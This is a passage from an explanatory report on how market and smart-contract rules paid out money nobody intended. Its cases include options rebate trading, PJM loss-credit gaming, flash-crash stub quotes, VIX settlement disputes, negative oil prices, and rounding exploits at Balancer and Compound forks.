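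In September 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, accused two friends, Suyun Gu and Yong Lee, of getting round this. The SEC's complaint (2021) describes an exchange that charged a fee of 50 cents per contract and paid a rebate of up to 53 cents, covering the difference to attract orders. One broker passed 43 cents of the rebate to its customers. A customer who received that and paid the fee would have lost 7 cents per contract, but other brokers didn't pass the exchange's fees on to customers. According to the SEC, Gu and Lee used accounts of both kinds, so they collected the rebate while another firm paid the fee.

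They traded mainly put options, which give the holder the right to sell a share at a set price. The SEC alleged that they chose options other traders were unlikely to want, so that their own orders would trade with each other. One option gave the right to sell Rocket Companies shares for $5 when they traded at about $27. Gu allegedly sold 500 of these contracts to himself and bought them back within 35 seconds. He ended with the same position he started with and $430 in rebates.

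The SEC counted about 11,430 such trades by Gu between February and April 2021. He collected at least $1.37 million in rebates and kept at least $668,671 after commissions and fees. Lee traded less and kept $51,334.

A reviewer who checked only the exchange's price list would have found a possible gain of 3 cents per contract at the highest rebate. The larger gain came from combining that price list with two brokers' pricing policies, each reasonable for ordinary customers. The reviewer would have had to trace the payments through all three firms to find it.

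The SEC also accused Gu of misleading brokers about his strategy and, after they froze his accounts, of trading through accounts in other people's names. According to the SEC's announcement (2021), Lee settled without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to return his gains with interest and pay a $25,000 penalty. The SEC continued its case against Gu, who had argued in testimony that trading with oneself was illegal only if the trader meant to manipulate the market or create a false one.

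### PJM's line-loss surplus

PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia. Power lines lose some energy as heat, and the loss grows faster than the amount of power they carry. PJM charges for losses at the marginal rate, which is the extra loss caused by the last unit of power. This rate is higher than the average, so PJM collects more than the cost of the lost energy and has to pay out the surplus.

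The surplus at first went to the utilities that supply customers, because they paid for the fixed costs of the grid. Financial traders, who bet on electricity prices without handling any power, wanted a share. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. City Power Marketing, LLC* (2016) recounts how FERC refused in March 2008 and partly reversed itself that October. FERC still worried that traders might "conduct trades simply to receive a larger credit". But traders in one product, the up-to congestion trade, paid for space on the grid, and FERC thought excluding them might be discriminatory. FERC identified the risk some twenty months before the trades in these cases, yet it approved a rule exposed to it.

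An up-to congestion trade is a bet that the price difference between two places will be larger in real time than in the day-ahead market. In the court's example, the difference is $30 per MWh a day ahead and $45 in real time, so a trade of 100 MW for an hour makes $1,500. The same trade in the opposite direction loses $1,500. A trader who placed both had no net bet, but under PJM's rule both trades counted towards a share of the surplus if the trader had paid to reserve transmission.

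Each hour, PJM calculated a participant's share of the surplus by dividing its eligible volume by the total eligible volume. The prize pot in the first section was divided the same way, but here participants had to pay for the volume that earned them a share. Suppose the surplus for one hour is $100,000 and ordinary users account for all 80,000 MWh of eligible volume, so they receive $1.25 per MWh. A trader then adds 20,000 MWh of offsetting trades at a cost of 80 cents per MWh, which reduces the credit to $1.00 per MWh. The trader receives $20,000, pays $16,000 and keeps $4,000, while the ordinary users receive $20,000 less.

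If the surplus were only $60,000, the credit would be 60 cents and the trader would lose money. Houlian Chen, one of the traders in these cases, worked out that the credits would cover his costs in cold winters and hot summers but not in mild weather, so a trial of the rule in April might not have revealed the problem.

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015) against Chen and the Powhatan Energy Fund describes how Chen's trading changed. From 2007 he made fairly small trades based on price forecasts. In October 2009 he learned that his past trades had earned credits, and he began to choose pairs of places whose prices usually moved together, so that his profits depended more on the credits than before and less on price changes. On 30 May 2010 one of those prices jumped and he lost $176,000 in three hours. From 1 June he traded in both directions between the same two places, which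 removed almost all the price risk.

Powhatan's investors had Chen trade 20 MW for them for every 1 MW he traded for his own company. FERC's staff calculated that he and the funds made a tenth of all transmission reservations in PJM that summer, measured by capacity, and that they cost other participants more than $10 million. FERC ordered them to return about $4.7 million in profits. As in the example, the traders had to pay for the volume, so they gained less than the others lost.

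City Power, another trading firm, worked out the same idea in July 2010 after noticing other traders' unusually large reservations. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015) against City Power describes three versions. The firm made $455,730 from trades in opposite directions and $106,401 from trades between two points that always had the same price. One partner feared that the second version would attract the market monitor's attention, so the firm moved to a third, trading between two points whose prices were usually close but not identical.

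This third version is the clearest example of a credit making a losing trade profitable. The trades gained $100,642 from price changes but cost $532,060 to place, so they lost about $431,000. With the credits, City Power made $716,227. PJM could have caught the first version by cancelling out each participant's opposite trades before calculating the shares, but that wouldn't have caught the other two.

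PJM began looking into the trades after another market participant complained in late July about the volume of reservations, and it reported the trades to FERC in August.

### Can following the rules be manipulation?

JPMorgan's California bids were all within the permitted price range, and PJM's tariff didn't prohibit offsetting trades. The traders could therefore argue that they had read the rules correctly and that the operators should have written better ones. FERC did find that JPMorgan broke a Midwestern rule by misstating how long a plant needed to run, but most of its case against the company didn't depend on a breach of that kind.

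Powhatan made this argument at length. It called the use of loopholes a "time-honored tradition" and claimed that traders who exploit them do the rule makers a service by exposing inefficiencies. Chen and the funds pointed out that PJM could see every trade and that they had made no false statements. They treated the credit as part of the price, like any other cost or benefit of a trade, and added that nobody was entitled to a particular share of the surplus.

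FERC reasoned that conduct can deceive without a false statement. Its enforcement staff concluded that JPMorgan's bids "falsely appeared economic" to the operators' software, although the company expected to lose money at market prices and make it back through compensation. FERC applied similar reasoning to trades in PJM, where each trade in an offsetting pair looked like an ordinary bet on prices, and only someone who looked at both could see that the trader wasn't betting on prices.

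It is odd to say that traders deceived software that only compares numbers, especially when those numbers were binding offers. FERC's position makes more sense if a trader who submits a bid also implies something about its purpose, for instance that an up-to congestion trade is a bet on congestion. PJM's tariff did not require such a purpose for payment.

The traders compared themselves to wind farms, which sometimes offer power at zero or negative prices because they receive a tax credit for generating it. Neither the wind farm nor the trader would make the offer without the outside payment. But the wind farm produces the electricity that the credit is meant to reward, while two offsetting trades produce nothing. Powhatan could still reasonably point out that FERC had allowed traders a share of the surplus because they helped pay for the grid, and that it had paid for its own reservations.

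Chen's other defence was that he hoped one half of a pair would be rejected, leaving him with a potentially lucrative bet. The evidence was weak. FERC found that he had scheduled more than 2.6 million MWh for one of his companies without any half being rejected. He had also written in March 2010 that he wouldn't make some of his trades without the credit.

FERC refused to limit manipulation to breaches of written rules because it could not list every possible abuse in advance. JPMorgan, for example, kept finding new strategies as the operators changed their tariffs. But this approach means a trader can't always tell from the rulebook what is allowed. *Ferc targets power market gaming with JP Morgan fine*, a Risk.net article on the settlement, reports that compliance specialists and former FERC officials thought such strategies might previously have passed as legal. Akin Gump's *Federal Court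 Upholds FERC’s Expansive Use of Anti-Market Manipulation Rule* calls FERC's approach controversial and says it may be vulnerable in court when a case involves no clearer misrepresentation.

Two federal district courts nevertheless accepted that trades of this kind could be fraud. In August 2016 the court in Washington refused to dismiss the case against City Power. In March 2018 a court in Ohio let FERC pursue $42 million in penalties against another firm, Coaltrain Energy, according to Steptoe's *Court Allows FERC Market Manipulation Claim to Proceed*. Because a court at that stage must assume that the regulator's factual allegations are true, the rulings upheld FERC's legal theory, but FERC still had to prove that the traders had done what it alleged.

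### How the Powhatan and City Power cases ended

FERC had ordered City Power and its founder to pay $15 million in penalties and return about $1.3 million. They refused, and FERC sued. The court decided to treat the dispute as an ordinary civil case, which allowed City Power to seek its own evidence. In January 2017, the court granted part of the firm's request for evidence. City Power settled later that year, before a trial.

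The Powhatan case lasted much longer, in part because the two sides spent years arguing over whether FERC had sued in time. An appeals court ruled for FERC on that point in February 2020. According to Sidley's *FERC v. Powhatan Energy Fund, LLC Saga Ends With Default Judgment*, Chen and his companies settled in October 2021. They accepted the facts without admitting or denying the violations and agreed to return $600,000. FERC had originally ordered them to pay $13 million in penalties and return about $1.25 million.

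Powhatan filed for bankruptcy in February 2022, saying it could no longer afford to fight FERC (Boshart, 2022). In March 2023 a court in Virginia awarded FERC the full $20,265,108 by default, after the bankruptcy trustee agreed not to oppose the judgment, so the court never held a trial on whether Powhatan's trades were fraudulent. FERC had also agreed to collect only through the bankruptcy. In July 2025 the trustee proposed to pay FERC $24,815.91, about 12 cents for every $100 of the award (Carickhoff, 2025, *Notice of Trustee's Final Report and Applications for Compensation*).

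## What happens when prices are zero, negative or absurd?

The traders in PJM and California profited at fairly ordinary market prices. Exchange rules can also fail when a price moves outside its usual range. US exchanges had assumed that a dealer required to quote a price would quote a reasonable one, that the cheapest options in a formula would hardly affect its result, and, for many years, that oil prices would never fall below zero.

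### One-cent bids on 6 May 2010

A market maker is a firm that commits to continuously offering to buy and sell a share, so that other people have someone to trade with. Until December 2010, a US market maker that didn't want to trade could meet this duty with stub quotes, which were placeholders far from the market price, such as a bid of one cent and an offer at $100,000. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes* (2010) describes an order type that NYSE Arca provided for this purpose, the "standard Q", which bid $0.01 and offered to sell at twice the previous day's closing price.

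Stub quotes do no harm while better quotes are available. Suppose a share trades at $40, with real bids at $39.99 and $39.95 and a stub quote at $0.01. A market order executes at the best available price, whatever that is, so selling 100 shares this way brings in about $3,999. If the two real bidders withdraw, the same order brings in $1. Many investors also leave stop-loss orders, which become market orders once the price falls to a chosen level. A sharp fall therefore triggers more market orders to sell just as bidders are withdrawing.

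On 6 May 2010, shortly after 2:30 p.m., US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), they reported that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. The other 14% fell further, and some traded at one cent.

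Only a small part of the day's trading took place at absurd prices. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the final joint report, investors traded about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

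Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares and have to buy them back later, accounted for about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m., and about 90% in the next five minutes. Someone who sells short at one cent can gain at most a cent per share and may lose as much as the price recovers, so it is unlikely that many of these sellers chose the price.

### Cancelling the trades

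The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled trades made at more than 60% above or below the 2:40 price. About 70% of the securities involved were exchange-traded funds, which usually hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the event, and it led to very different outcomes for nearly identical trades. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, the cut-off was $16. An investor who had sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while one who had sold at $16.10 lost $23.90 per share.

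Cancelling trades could also hurt buyers. A trader who bought 100 shares at $15 and resold them at $38 a few minutes later would have gained $2,300. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase but not the sale, the trader would owe 100 shares, have to buy them at about $40, and lose about $200. Traders who expect this may not buy during the next crash, when buyers are most needed. The joint staff wanted cancellations to be more consistent and predictable, and in September 2010 the SEC approved thresholds fixed in advance, such as 30% for an event that affects more than twenty stocks.

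### Price bands for market makers

In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that effectively banned stub quotes from 6 December. A market maker now had to keep its quotes within a set distance of the best bid and offer on any exchange. The announcement by the SEC (2010) gives these limits:

| Securities | Furthest a new quote may be | Distance at which the firm must replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Large stocks and some funds, 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 8% | 9.5% |
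| The same securities near the open and close | 20% | 21.5% |
| Other exchange-listed shares | 30% | 31.5% |

When the best bid is $40, a market maker in a large stock can bid no lower than $36.80. If the best bid then rises to about $40.66, a bid of $36.80 is 9.5% below it, and the firm has to raise its bid.

The band moves with the market, so it doesn't set a minimum price. If every other bidder leaves and sellers use up the bid at $36.80, the market maker may base its next quote on that last sale and bid $33.86. Ten such steps would take the price to about $17.38. A separate rule, introduced that summer, paused trading in a large stock that moved more than 10% in five minutes, and the second step would trigger it. This probably explains why the band is 8% when the pause is available and 20% when it isn't.

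Market orders still accept any price. Justin Schack, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, told InvestmentNews in *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* that the ban didn't necessarily solve the problems with how brokers had routed orders during the crash. From 2013 the exchanges also refused to execute trades outside a moving price range. On 24 August 2015 that system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts prevented trades at absurd prices, but left investors in those securities without a price for some minutes.

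### How one small bid changes the VIX

The VIX is an index that Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, calculates from the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These are puts, like the ones Gu traded for rebates, and calls, which give the right to buy at a set price (the strike) instead of to sell. Both cost more when traders expect large moves, so the VIX measures how much movement they expect over the next 30 days. Without a small correction and an interest term, the formula is:

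σ² = (2 / T) × the sum of (ΔK / K²) × Q(K), and VIX = 100 × σ

Here T is the time to expiry in years, K is an option's strike, ΔK is the gap between neighbouring strikes, and Q(K) is the option's price. Dividing by K² gives more weight to options with low strikes. With equal gaps, a one-dollar change in the price of a put with a strike of 1,400 counts about 3.7 times as much as the same change for a put with a strike of 2,690.

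Options far from the current index level often have no buyers, and their quoted prices mean little, so Cboe needs a cutoff for its calculation. Cboe's *Modified HOSS Opening Procedures and Special Opening Quotation and Settlement Methodology* (2018) sets out the rule. Cboe starts near the current level and moves outward, skipping any option with a bid of zero. After two zero bids in a row, it excludes all options further out.

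Suppose the bids on ten puts, moving outward, are 20, 15, 10, 5, 0, 5, 0, 0, 5 and 5 cents. The formula uses the first four and the sixth, then stops at the two consecutive zeros. If somebody bids 5 cents for the seventh put, there are no longer two zeros in a row, and the formula uses eight options instead of five. Each added option counts at its full price. If an option doesn't trade, its price is the midpoint between the bid and the offer, so an option with a bid of 5 cents and an offer of 45 cents enters the sum at 25 cents.

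On most days this affects only a published number, but once a month the VIX also determines the final payment on futures and options worth billions of dollars. To set that payment, Cboe calculates a special VIX from an opening auction in the S&P 500 options. Unfilled buy orders in the auction count as bids, so an option can enter the calculation even if the first public quote shows no bid for it.

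### The evidence of manipulation

Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at VIX settlement, but only in the options used to calculate the VIX. The jump was larger in options with a heavier or discontinuous influence on the index.

They then tested innocent explanations, chiefly that traders were hedging or had agreed to trade at a time when many others would be trading. These explanations did not fit the differences between puts and calls, or the number of contracts outstanding before and after settlement. They also looked at a similar European volatility contract, which settles on a half-hour average, so pushing prices briefly is much less useful. Its options did not show the same pattern. They concluded that the evidence was consistent with manipulation, but they did not identify a manipulator.

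The effect on prices was large but short-lived. Griffin's Bloomberg article *Does the VIX Need Fixing?* (2018) reports that on 18 April 2018 the settlement value differed by more than 12% from the VIX that Cboe calculated seconds later, a distortion he put at over $200 million. Settlements could also come out low. Bloomberg's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports that on 20 December 2017 the VIX settled at 8.75, 13% below the previous day's close. In 2017, 42% of monthly settlements fell outside the VIX's trading range that day, compared with an average of 15% over the previous decade.

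### Cboe's explanation

Cboe called the manipulation claims "without merit". It argued that some gap between the settlement value and the ordinary VIX is normal, because the settlement uses the prices of completed option trades, while the ordinary VIX uses midpoints between bids and offers. If most people in the auction want to buy, trades happen near the offers and the settlement comes out high.

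The exchange also said the burst of trading could have come from traders whose VIX futures were about to expire and who wanted to keep the same exposure. They can do this by buying the S&P 500 options that the formula uses, in the same proportions, and have no reason to buy any others. On 18 April one participant submitted an order for 212,000 contracts across a wide range of strikes, and Cboe pointed out that the proportions matched the formula.

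Griffin replied that buying in those proportions is also the cheapest way to move the index. He noted that the trader had paid 40 cents for a put with a strike of 1,400, which would pay off only if the S&P 500 fell by 48% within a month. The 40 cents was three or four times the put's price a few minutes earlier or later. CAIA's *The CBOE and VIX* (2018) summarises a related point from Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, that traders with innocent reasons usually try hard not to move the price against themselves.

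This is less convincing for a trader who is replacing expiring futures. If the auction raises the price of the options, it also raises the final payment on the futures. The two roughly cancel out, so the trader has little reason to care about the price.

Griffin asked Cboe to publish trading data with anonymous identifiers, to show whether the large buyer also held VIX futures or options. That would help, but a hedger and a manipulator would both hold them, so the size of the VIX position relative to the options bought would be more informative. A hedger's two positions should roughly match, while a manipulator would need a VIX position large enough to gain more than those options cost.

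### A rebuttal with a different question

In *Has the VIX Been Manipulated?*, Saha, Malkiel and Rinaudo looked for signs in daily data that the VIX had become artificial. They fitted a model to the years 1998 to 2007 that predicted each day's VIX from the S&P 500's recent returns and volatility, and it explained about 74% of the variation. They then applied the model to January 2008 to April 2018, the period of the alleged manipulation. Excluding the financial crisis of late 2008, its errors were no larger than in the earlier period.

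They also examined 234 days on which VIX contracts expired. The model's error was unusually large on 11 of them, or 4.7%, when about 5% would be expected by chance. When they used settlement values instead of closing values, the count was 10.

The result for closing values is useful because it suggests that whatever happened in the auction did not distort the VIX for the rest of the day. The test of settlement values is much weaker. With the VIX at 16, a deviation of 12% is about 2 points, and the model's average error after 2007 was 2.7 points, so the distortion that Griffin complained about would usually fall within the model's ordinary error. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a study of brief distortions needs intraday data, and that their findings are "not necessarily incongruent" with those of Griffin and Shams. They still conclude that the settlement prices were not artificial, but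 their test is too coarse to establish that.

Cboe's futures exchange has accused one firm, DRW Securities, of improper orders in similar auctions for volatility indexes on emerging-market shares and crude oil. It alleged that on nine occasions DRW had in effect artificially expanded the number of orders that the settlement took into account. DRW paid about $1.5 million in January 2018 without admitting guilt. The case shows that Cboe considered the danger real, but those auctions were much smaller than the one for the VIX.

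Investors also sued, alleging that unnamed traders had placed orders to avoid two zero bids in a row, according to midpage's summary of *In re Chicago Board Options* (2020). The court dismissed the claims against Cboe without a trial on what the traders had done, so it remains disputed whether anyone manipulated the VIX settlement itself, and for how much.

From 30 April 2018, Cboe let all its market makers in S&P 500 options submit quotes in the auction, where previously only the lead ones could, and it published information about imbalances more often. With more participants, a single large order should have less influence. Cboe kept the two-zero rule. Since Cboe changed the procedure while insisting that it had worked as intended, these payments only partly meet the test for unintended transfers.

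### Oil at −$37.63 a barrel

A crude oil future is a promise to buy or sell oil in a given month at a price agreed now. The main US contract covers 1,000 barrels of West Texas Intermediate, delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma. Most traders don't want the oil, so they sell their contracts before expiry. Anyone still holding one at expiry has to take delivery.

The price of oil can fall below zero because whoever holds the contract must take the oil and store it. Suppose the oil will be worth $20 a barrel in a month, and storing it until then costs $50 a barrel for a holder without a tank and $40 for a trader with one. The holder would lose $30 by keeping the contract, so would be better off paying the trader $25 to take it. The trader could accept the $25, store the oil and still gain $5. Sellers of electricity bid below zero for a similar reason when stopping a plant costs more than running it.

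By April 2020, the pandemic had cut demand for oil faster than producers had cut supply. The CFTC's *Interim Staff Report* (2020) says the tanks at Cushing went from about half full in mid-March to 76% full by 17 April, and press reports suggested that customers had already booked most or all of the rest. The contract for May delivery was due to expire on 21 April.

Trading for 20 April opened at $17.73 a barrel. The price fell below zero at about 2:08 p.m., reached −$40.32 at 2:29 and settled at −$37.63. A trader who bought one contract at the opening price could have expected to lose at most $17,730, even if oil became worthless, but had lost $55,360 by the settlement.

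From 3 April, the exchange, NYMEX, and its owner, CME, had warned firms in a series of notices that some energy contracts might trade below zero, and had given them a system on which to test their software. The usual models for valuing oil options take the logarithm of the price, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so CME also planned to switch to the Bachelier model, which doesn't use one.

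### Software and savings products with a floor at zero

Interactive Brokers, an online broker, didn't adapt its software to negative prices in time, so some customers couldn't enter orders at those prices and were unable to sell as their losses grew. A day trader in Toronto, who started the day with $77,000 in his account, bought 212 contracts at what his screen showed as one cent a barrel. That night he learned that he owed the broker $9 million.

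In September 2021 the CFTC ordered Interactive Brokers to pay a $1.75 million penalty for failing to supervise its systems properly. The CFTC also faulted how the software had checked customers' margin, the deposit that covers possible losses. It set restitution at about $82.6 million, most or all of which the company had already paid. The broker therefore bore much of a loss that its contracts had initially placed on its customers.

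Bank of China sold a savings product called Yuanyou Bao, or "crude oil treasure", which followed the price of the US contract. Customers paid the full value of their oil in advance, so it seemed they could lose no more than they had put in. Trading in the product stopped at 10 p.m. in Beijing, about four hours before the price went below zero, and the bank then settled the accounts at −$37.63. At first it asked customers to pay what they owed beyond their deposits. After protests, it absorbed the losses below zero and returned a fifth of smaller customers' deposits. China's banking regulator fined the bank 50.5 million yuan.

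Small traders on NYMEX were mostly on the losing side too. Those with fewer than 350 contracts held 16,562 contracts to buy and 3,329 to sell at the start of the session. If they had all held their positions until settlement, they would together have lost about $740 million compared with the previous Friday's price. The actual loss was probably smaller, since many will have sold during the day.

### Why the price fell so far

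The CFTC's staff listed the lack of storage, the collapse in demand and an unusually large number of contracts still open, about 69% more than the average for that stage. They did not identify a cause or address whether anyone had traded abusively. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz objected on the day of publication. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* (2020), he called the report "incomplete and inadequate" because it gave only general economic conditions and aggregate statistics.

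Scarce storage can explain why the price could fall below zero, but it explains the timing less well. The price was positive again by about 8 p.m. the same day, and the contract expired on 21 April at $10.01, though Cushing had not gained much storage overnight. Berkovitz (2020) pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Recent Trading* that futures prices also moved away from physical oil prices just when the two should have been converging.

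NYMEX's method for calculating the settlement price may have contributed. It used only trades made between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m., while about a fifth of the day's volume in the May contract came from simple "trade at settlement" orders, in which buyer and seller agree earlier in the day to trade at or near the settlement price. A seller who uses one sets no minimum price, much like an investor with a market order on 6 May 2010. A buyer who uses one gains from a lower settlement price if they have already sold at a higher price. This incentive doesn't prove that anyone pushed the price down, and the staff report does not identify who held such positions.

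### When a limit helps

The fix for stub quotes was to add a limit. A one-cent bid carried no information about what a share was worth, and the market makers who posted it did not want to trade at that price, so banning it did little harm. In oil, the damage came partly from brokers and banks assuming that prices could not fall below zero, and the fix was to remove that assumption. If NYMEX had refused to allow trading below zero, holders of the May contract would still have had to take oil they couldn't store, but without the option of paying someone else to take it.

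A higher or lower limit would do little for the VIX, since even a settlement 12% out of line was an ordinary level for the index. The problem is that a small change in one bid can bring several options into the sum at once. Cboe could reduce the resulting jump by giving distant options gradually less weight, or by averaging over a longer period, as the European contract does. Either change would make it harder for honest hedgers to match the settlement exactly, which they can now do by trading in a single auction.

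The stock exchanges later cancelled share trades made at 60% below a price from minutes earlier, but NYMEX let the oil price of −$37.63 stand, although oil was above zero again within six hours. Judged by how the operators responded, the one-cent share trades were unintended transfers and the oil settlement was not. However, Interactive Brokers repaid customers who had traded at the same oil price, which suggests that their losses were unintended transfers.

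## How have smart contracts paid out money that nobody meant to pay?

A smart contract pays as soon as its code has run, and usually nobody can reverse the payment, whereas an exchange can cancel a strange trade because its staff control the records. MakerDAO's auctions gave ether away because few bidders could reach them. Other contracts have lost far more through rounding or a single wrong comparison between two numbers.

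### Why rounding needs a direction

Smart contracts count money in whole units, which are usually tiny. The smallest unit of ether is the wei, and a billion billion wei make one ether. A contract can't pay half a wei, so when a calculation produces a fraction, the code has to round it up or down. Rounding shifts up to one unit from one side to the other.

Suppose a pool sells pear tokens for apple tokens, and a pear is worth 1.1 apples. A user buying 9 pears should pay 9.9 apples. If the contract rounds the price up to 10 apples, the pool gains 0.1 apples. If it rounds down to 9, the pool loses 0.9 apples.

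Programmers usually round in the pool's favour. A user won't notice overpaying by a fraction of a wei, but if rounding lets users underpay, they can repeat the trade as often as they like.

The error is always less than one unit, so it matters more when the amounts involved are small. Losing one apple has no practical effect on a pool of a million, and the user would pay far more in network transaction fees than the apple was worth. A pool of ten apples would lose a tenth of its total.

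Even that error would be trivial if only ten wei were at stake, but it becomes dangerous when other calculations use the pool's contents. Many contracts calculate the price of a share, or the size of a permitted loan, from the ratio of two holdings. If both holdings are tiny, an error of one unit can change the ratio by 10%, and the contract may then apply that ratio to millions of dollars.

### How Balancer v2 undercharged

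Balancer is a DeFi exchange where users trade against liquidity pools, which are shared stocks of tokens priced by formula. People who supply tokens to a pool receive shares in it. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer's version 2 pools across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* traces the loss to a rounding error. A trader could name the exact amount they wanted to receive, and the contract calculated what they owed. Some tokens in these pools were wrapped versions of others and worth slightly more, so the contract first multiplied the requested amount by an exchange rate. It rounded the result down and therefore charged the trader for slightly less than they received.

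The developers rounded every amount in the same direction because they expected the impact "to be minimal", according to a code comment quoted by Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of the security company OpenZeppelin. In an earlier version of the comment, they also said that no error could arise unless someone changed how the multiplier worked. At that time the multiplier only adjusted for tokens with different numbers of decimal places, so it never produced a fraction. From July 2021 the developers included exchange rates in the multiplier for some types of pool, which did produce fractions, but they didn't change the rounding.

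In a full pool, the mistake cost a fraction of a wei per trade. But a trader could almost empty a full pool in the middle of a transaction by using two Balancer features together. One let users combine several trades and settle only the net result at the end, which saves fees. The other let them trade the pool's own shares like any other token.

Balancer also calculated the price of a pool's shares from the pool's contents. When only a few units were left in the pool, the rounding errors pushed that price far down. Traders who owed shares to the pool could then repay them cheaply and keep the tokens they had taken out.

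### What Balancer lost and got back

Estimates of the loss differ, partly because some exchanges running copies of Balancer's code, known as forks, lost money in the same way. An early count by Bankless, a crypto news outlet, puts the loss from Balancer's own pools at nearly $80 million across four networks. It lists the forks separately, with $3.4 million from Beets, $283,000 from Beethoven and about $12 million exposed at BEX, an exchange on the Berachain network. These figures add up to about $96 million, well below later totals, so the count was probably incomplete.

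Brener and colleagues put the combined loss for Balancer and its forks at more than $120 million, while BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts it at over $125 million. The often-repeated figure of $128 million dates from the day of the attack, when security firms were still adding up the losses. Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) attributes that figure to the firm Cyvers. CryptoSlate's *How 11 audits couldn’t stop Balancer’s $128 million hack redefining DeFi risks* reports that a similar total from PeckShield, another firm, includes $12.9 million from Berachain.

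In its own later report, Balancer put the stolen amount at $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. AMBCrypto adds that emergency measures "protected or recovered" $45.7 million, or 38%. That total combines money saved in very different ways. The table below takes the amount for the paused pools from AMBCrypto and the other amounts from a proposal to Balancer's token holders by Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*.

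| Money | Amount | How it was saved |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens issued by StakeWise | $19.7 million | StakeWise retrieved them from the attackers |
| Pools under attack | $3.9 million | Outside rescuers took the money and handed it over |
| Other pools with the same flaw | $4.1 million | Balancer and Certora emptied them before attackers did |
| Paused pools | $19.3 million | Balancer paused trading, and the money never left |

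The rows add up to $47 million, slightly more than AMBCrypto's total, probably because the two sources valued the tokens on different days. Only StakeWise's tokens were clearly recovered from the attackers, and they were worth about a sixth of the loss. AMBCrypto also reports that the attackers still controlled $75.4 million, which is the loss minus the whole $45.7 million. If the $121.1 million includes only money that left the pools, the attackers kept closer to $96 million.

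Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced in March 2026 that it would close and leave the exchange to its token holders, according to the blog post *The Balancer V2 Rounding Error* (2026).

### Empty lending markets at Hundred Finance and Sonne

Balancer's pools briefly became almost empty during an attack. Some lending services have had markets that were empty from the day they opened.

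Compound is a lending service whose second version, Compound v2, became the model for many others. It has a separate market for each token. A depositor receives shares in the market, and each share is worth the market's total assets divided by the number of shares. Depositors can use their shares as collateral to borrow other tokens.

In a market with only two shares, a rounding error of one share is half the total. Anyone can also make each share very valuable by sending tokens to the contract without receiving new shares. OtterSec's *Rounding bugs* observes that most people hadn't considered what happens when shares are worth a lot. The loss can spread beyond the empty market if its shares count as collateral, because someone can use their inflated value to borrow from the full markets next to it.

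Hundred Finance, which ran a copy of Compound's code, had set up two contracts for a token that represents bitcoin. Its users traded through one while the other was unused and empty (Behnke, 2023), and an attacker used the empty one in April 2023. Hundred's own report traced the loss to a rounding flaw that had been in Compound v2 since its launch, according to the summary *Hundred Finance Hacked for $6.8 Million* (2023). Behnke and BlockSec's *#6* (2024) both put the loss at $7.4 million. Hundred asked the attacker to return 90% of the money and offered $500,000 for information.

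Compound had run the same arithmetic in busy markets for years without harm. Anyone who copied the code had to know that a market must never be empty while its shares count as collateral, because the code didn't enforce this. By early 2024, BlockSec had counted more than 100 forks of Compound v2.

One of them, Sonne Finance, lost about $20 million on the Optimism network in May 2024, thirteen months after Hundred's loss. In its report, which blocmates' *Sonne Finance Exploited for $20 Million on Optimism, Markets on Base Safe* (2024) summarises, Sonne named a vulnerability in forks of Compound v2 as the cause. According to ForkLog, Compound experts had described the flaw publicly in 2023.

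Sonne's team had also planned to guard against it. The usual precaution is to open a market whose shares can't yet serve as collateral, deposit some money, and only then allow borrowing against the shares. Halborn, a security company, explains that Sonne scheduled these steps as separate transactions, which anyone could carry out after a two-day delay. An outsider could therefore make the shares usable as collateral while the market was still empty.

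During the attack, a researcher at the security firm Fuzzland made the flaw unusable by putting about $100 of the token into the new market. The researcher estimated that this saved $6.5 million, according to Unchained.

Such a loss doesn't always require rounding in the wrong direction. Gingu and Xie compare several later cases in which an empty market was the weak point, and two involved no such rounding. At Silo Finance, for example, a donation to an empty vault could inflate a figure that other calculations relied on.

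Rounding in the pool's favour isn't always enough either. Bunni, an exchange that lost $8.4 million in September 2025, deliberately rounded down its estimate of a pool's liquidity, because a lower estimate makes trades more expensive for the trader. According to BlockSec, this design relied on a pool holding reasonable amounts of both its tokens. When one of them had almost run out, the rounding badly distorted the estimate. Trail of Bits also considers rounding in the pool's favour insufficient where a user can carry out several operations in a row, since rounding that protects the pool in one step may cost it money in the next.

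### Compound's reward for no time at all

In September 2021, Compound paid out far too much through its rule for rewarding lenders and borrowers with its own token, COMP. To avoid constantly updating every account, Compound keeps a running total for each market of the reward earned per unit of deposits. When a user collects, the contract subtracts the last total recorded for that user from the current total and multiplies the difference by the user's balance.

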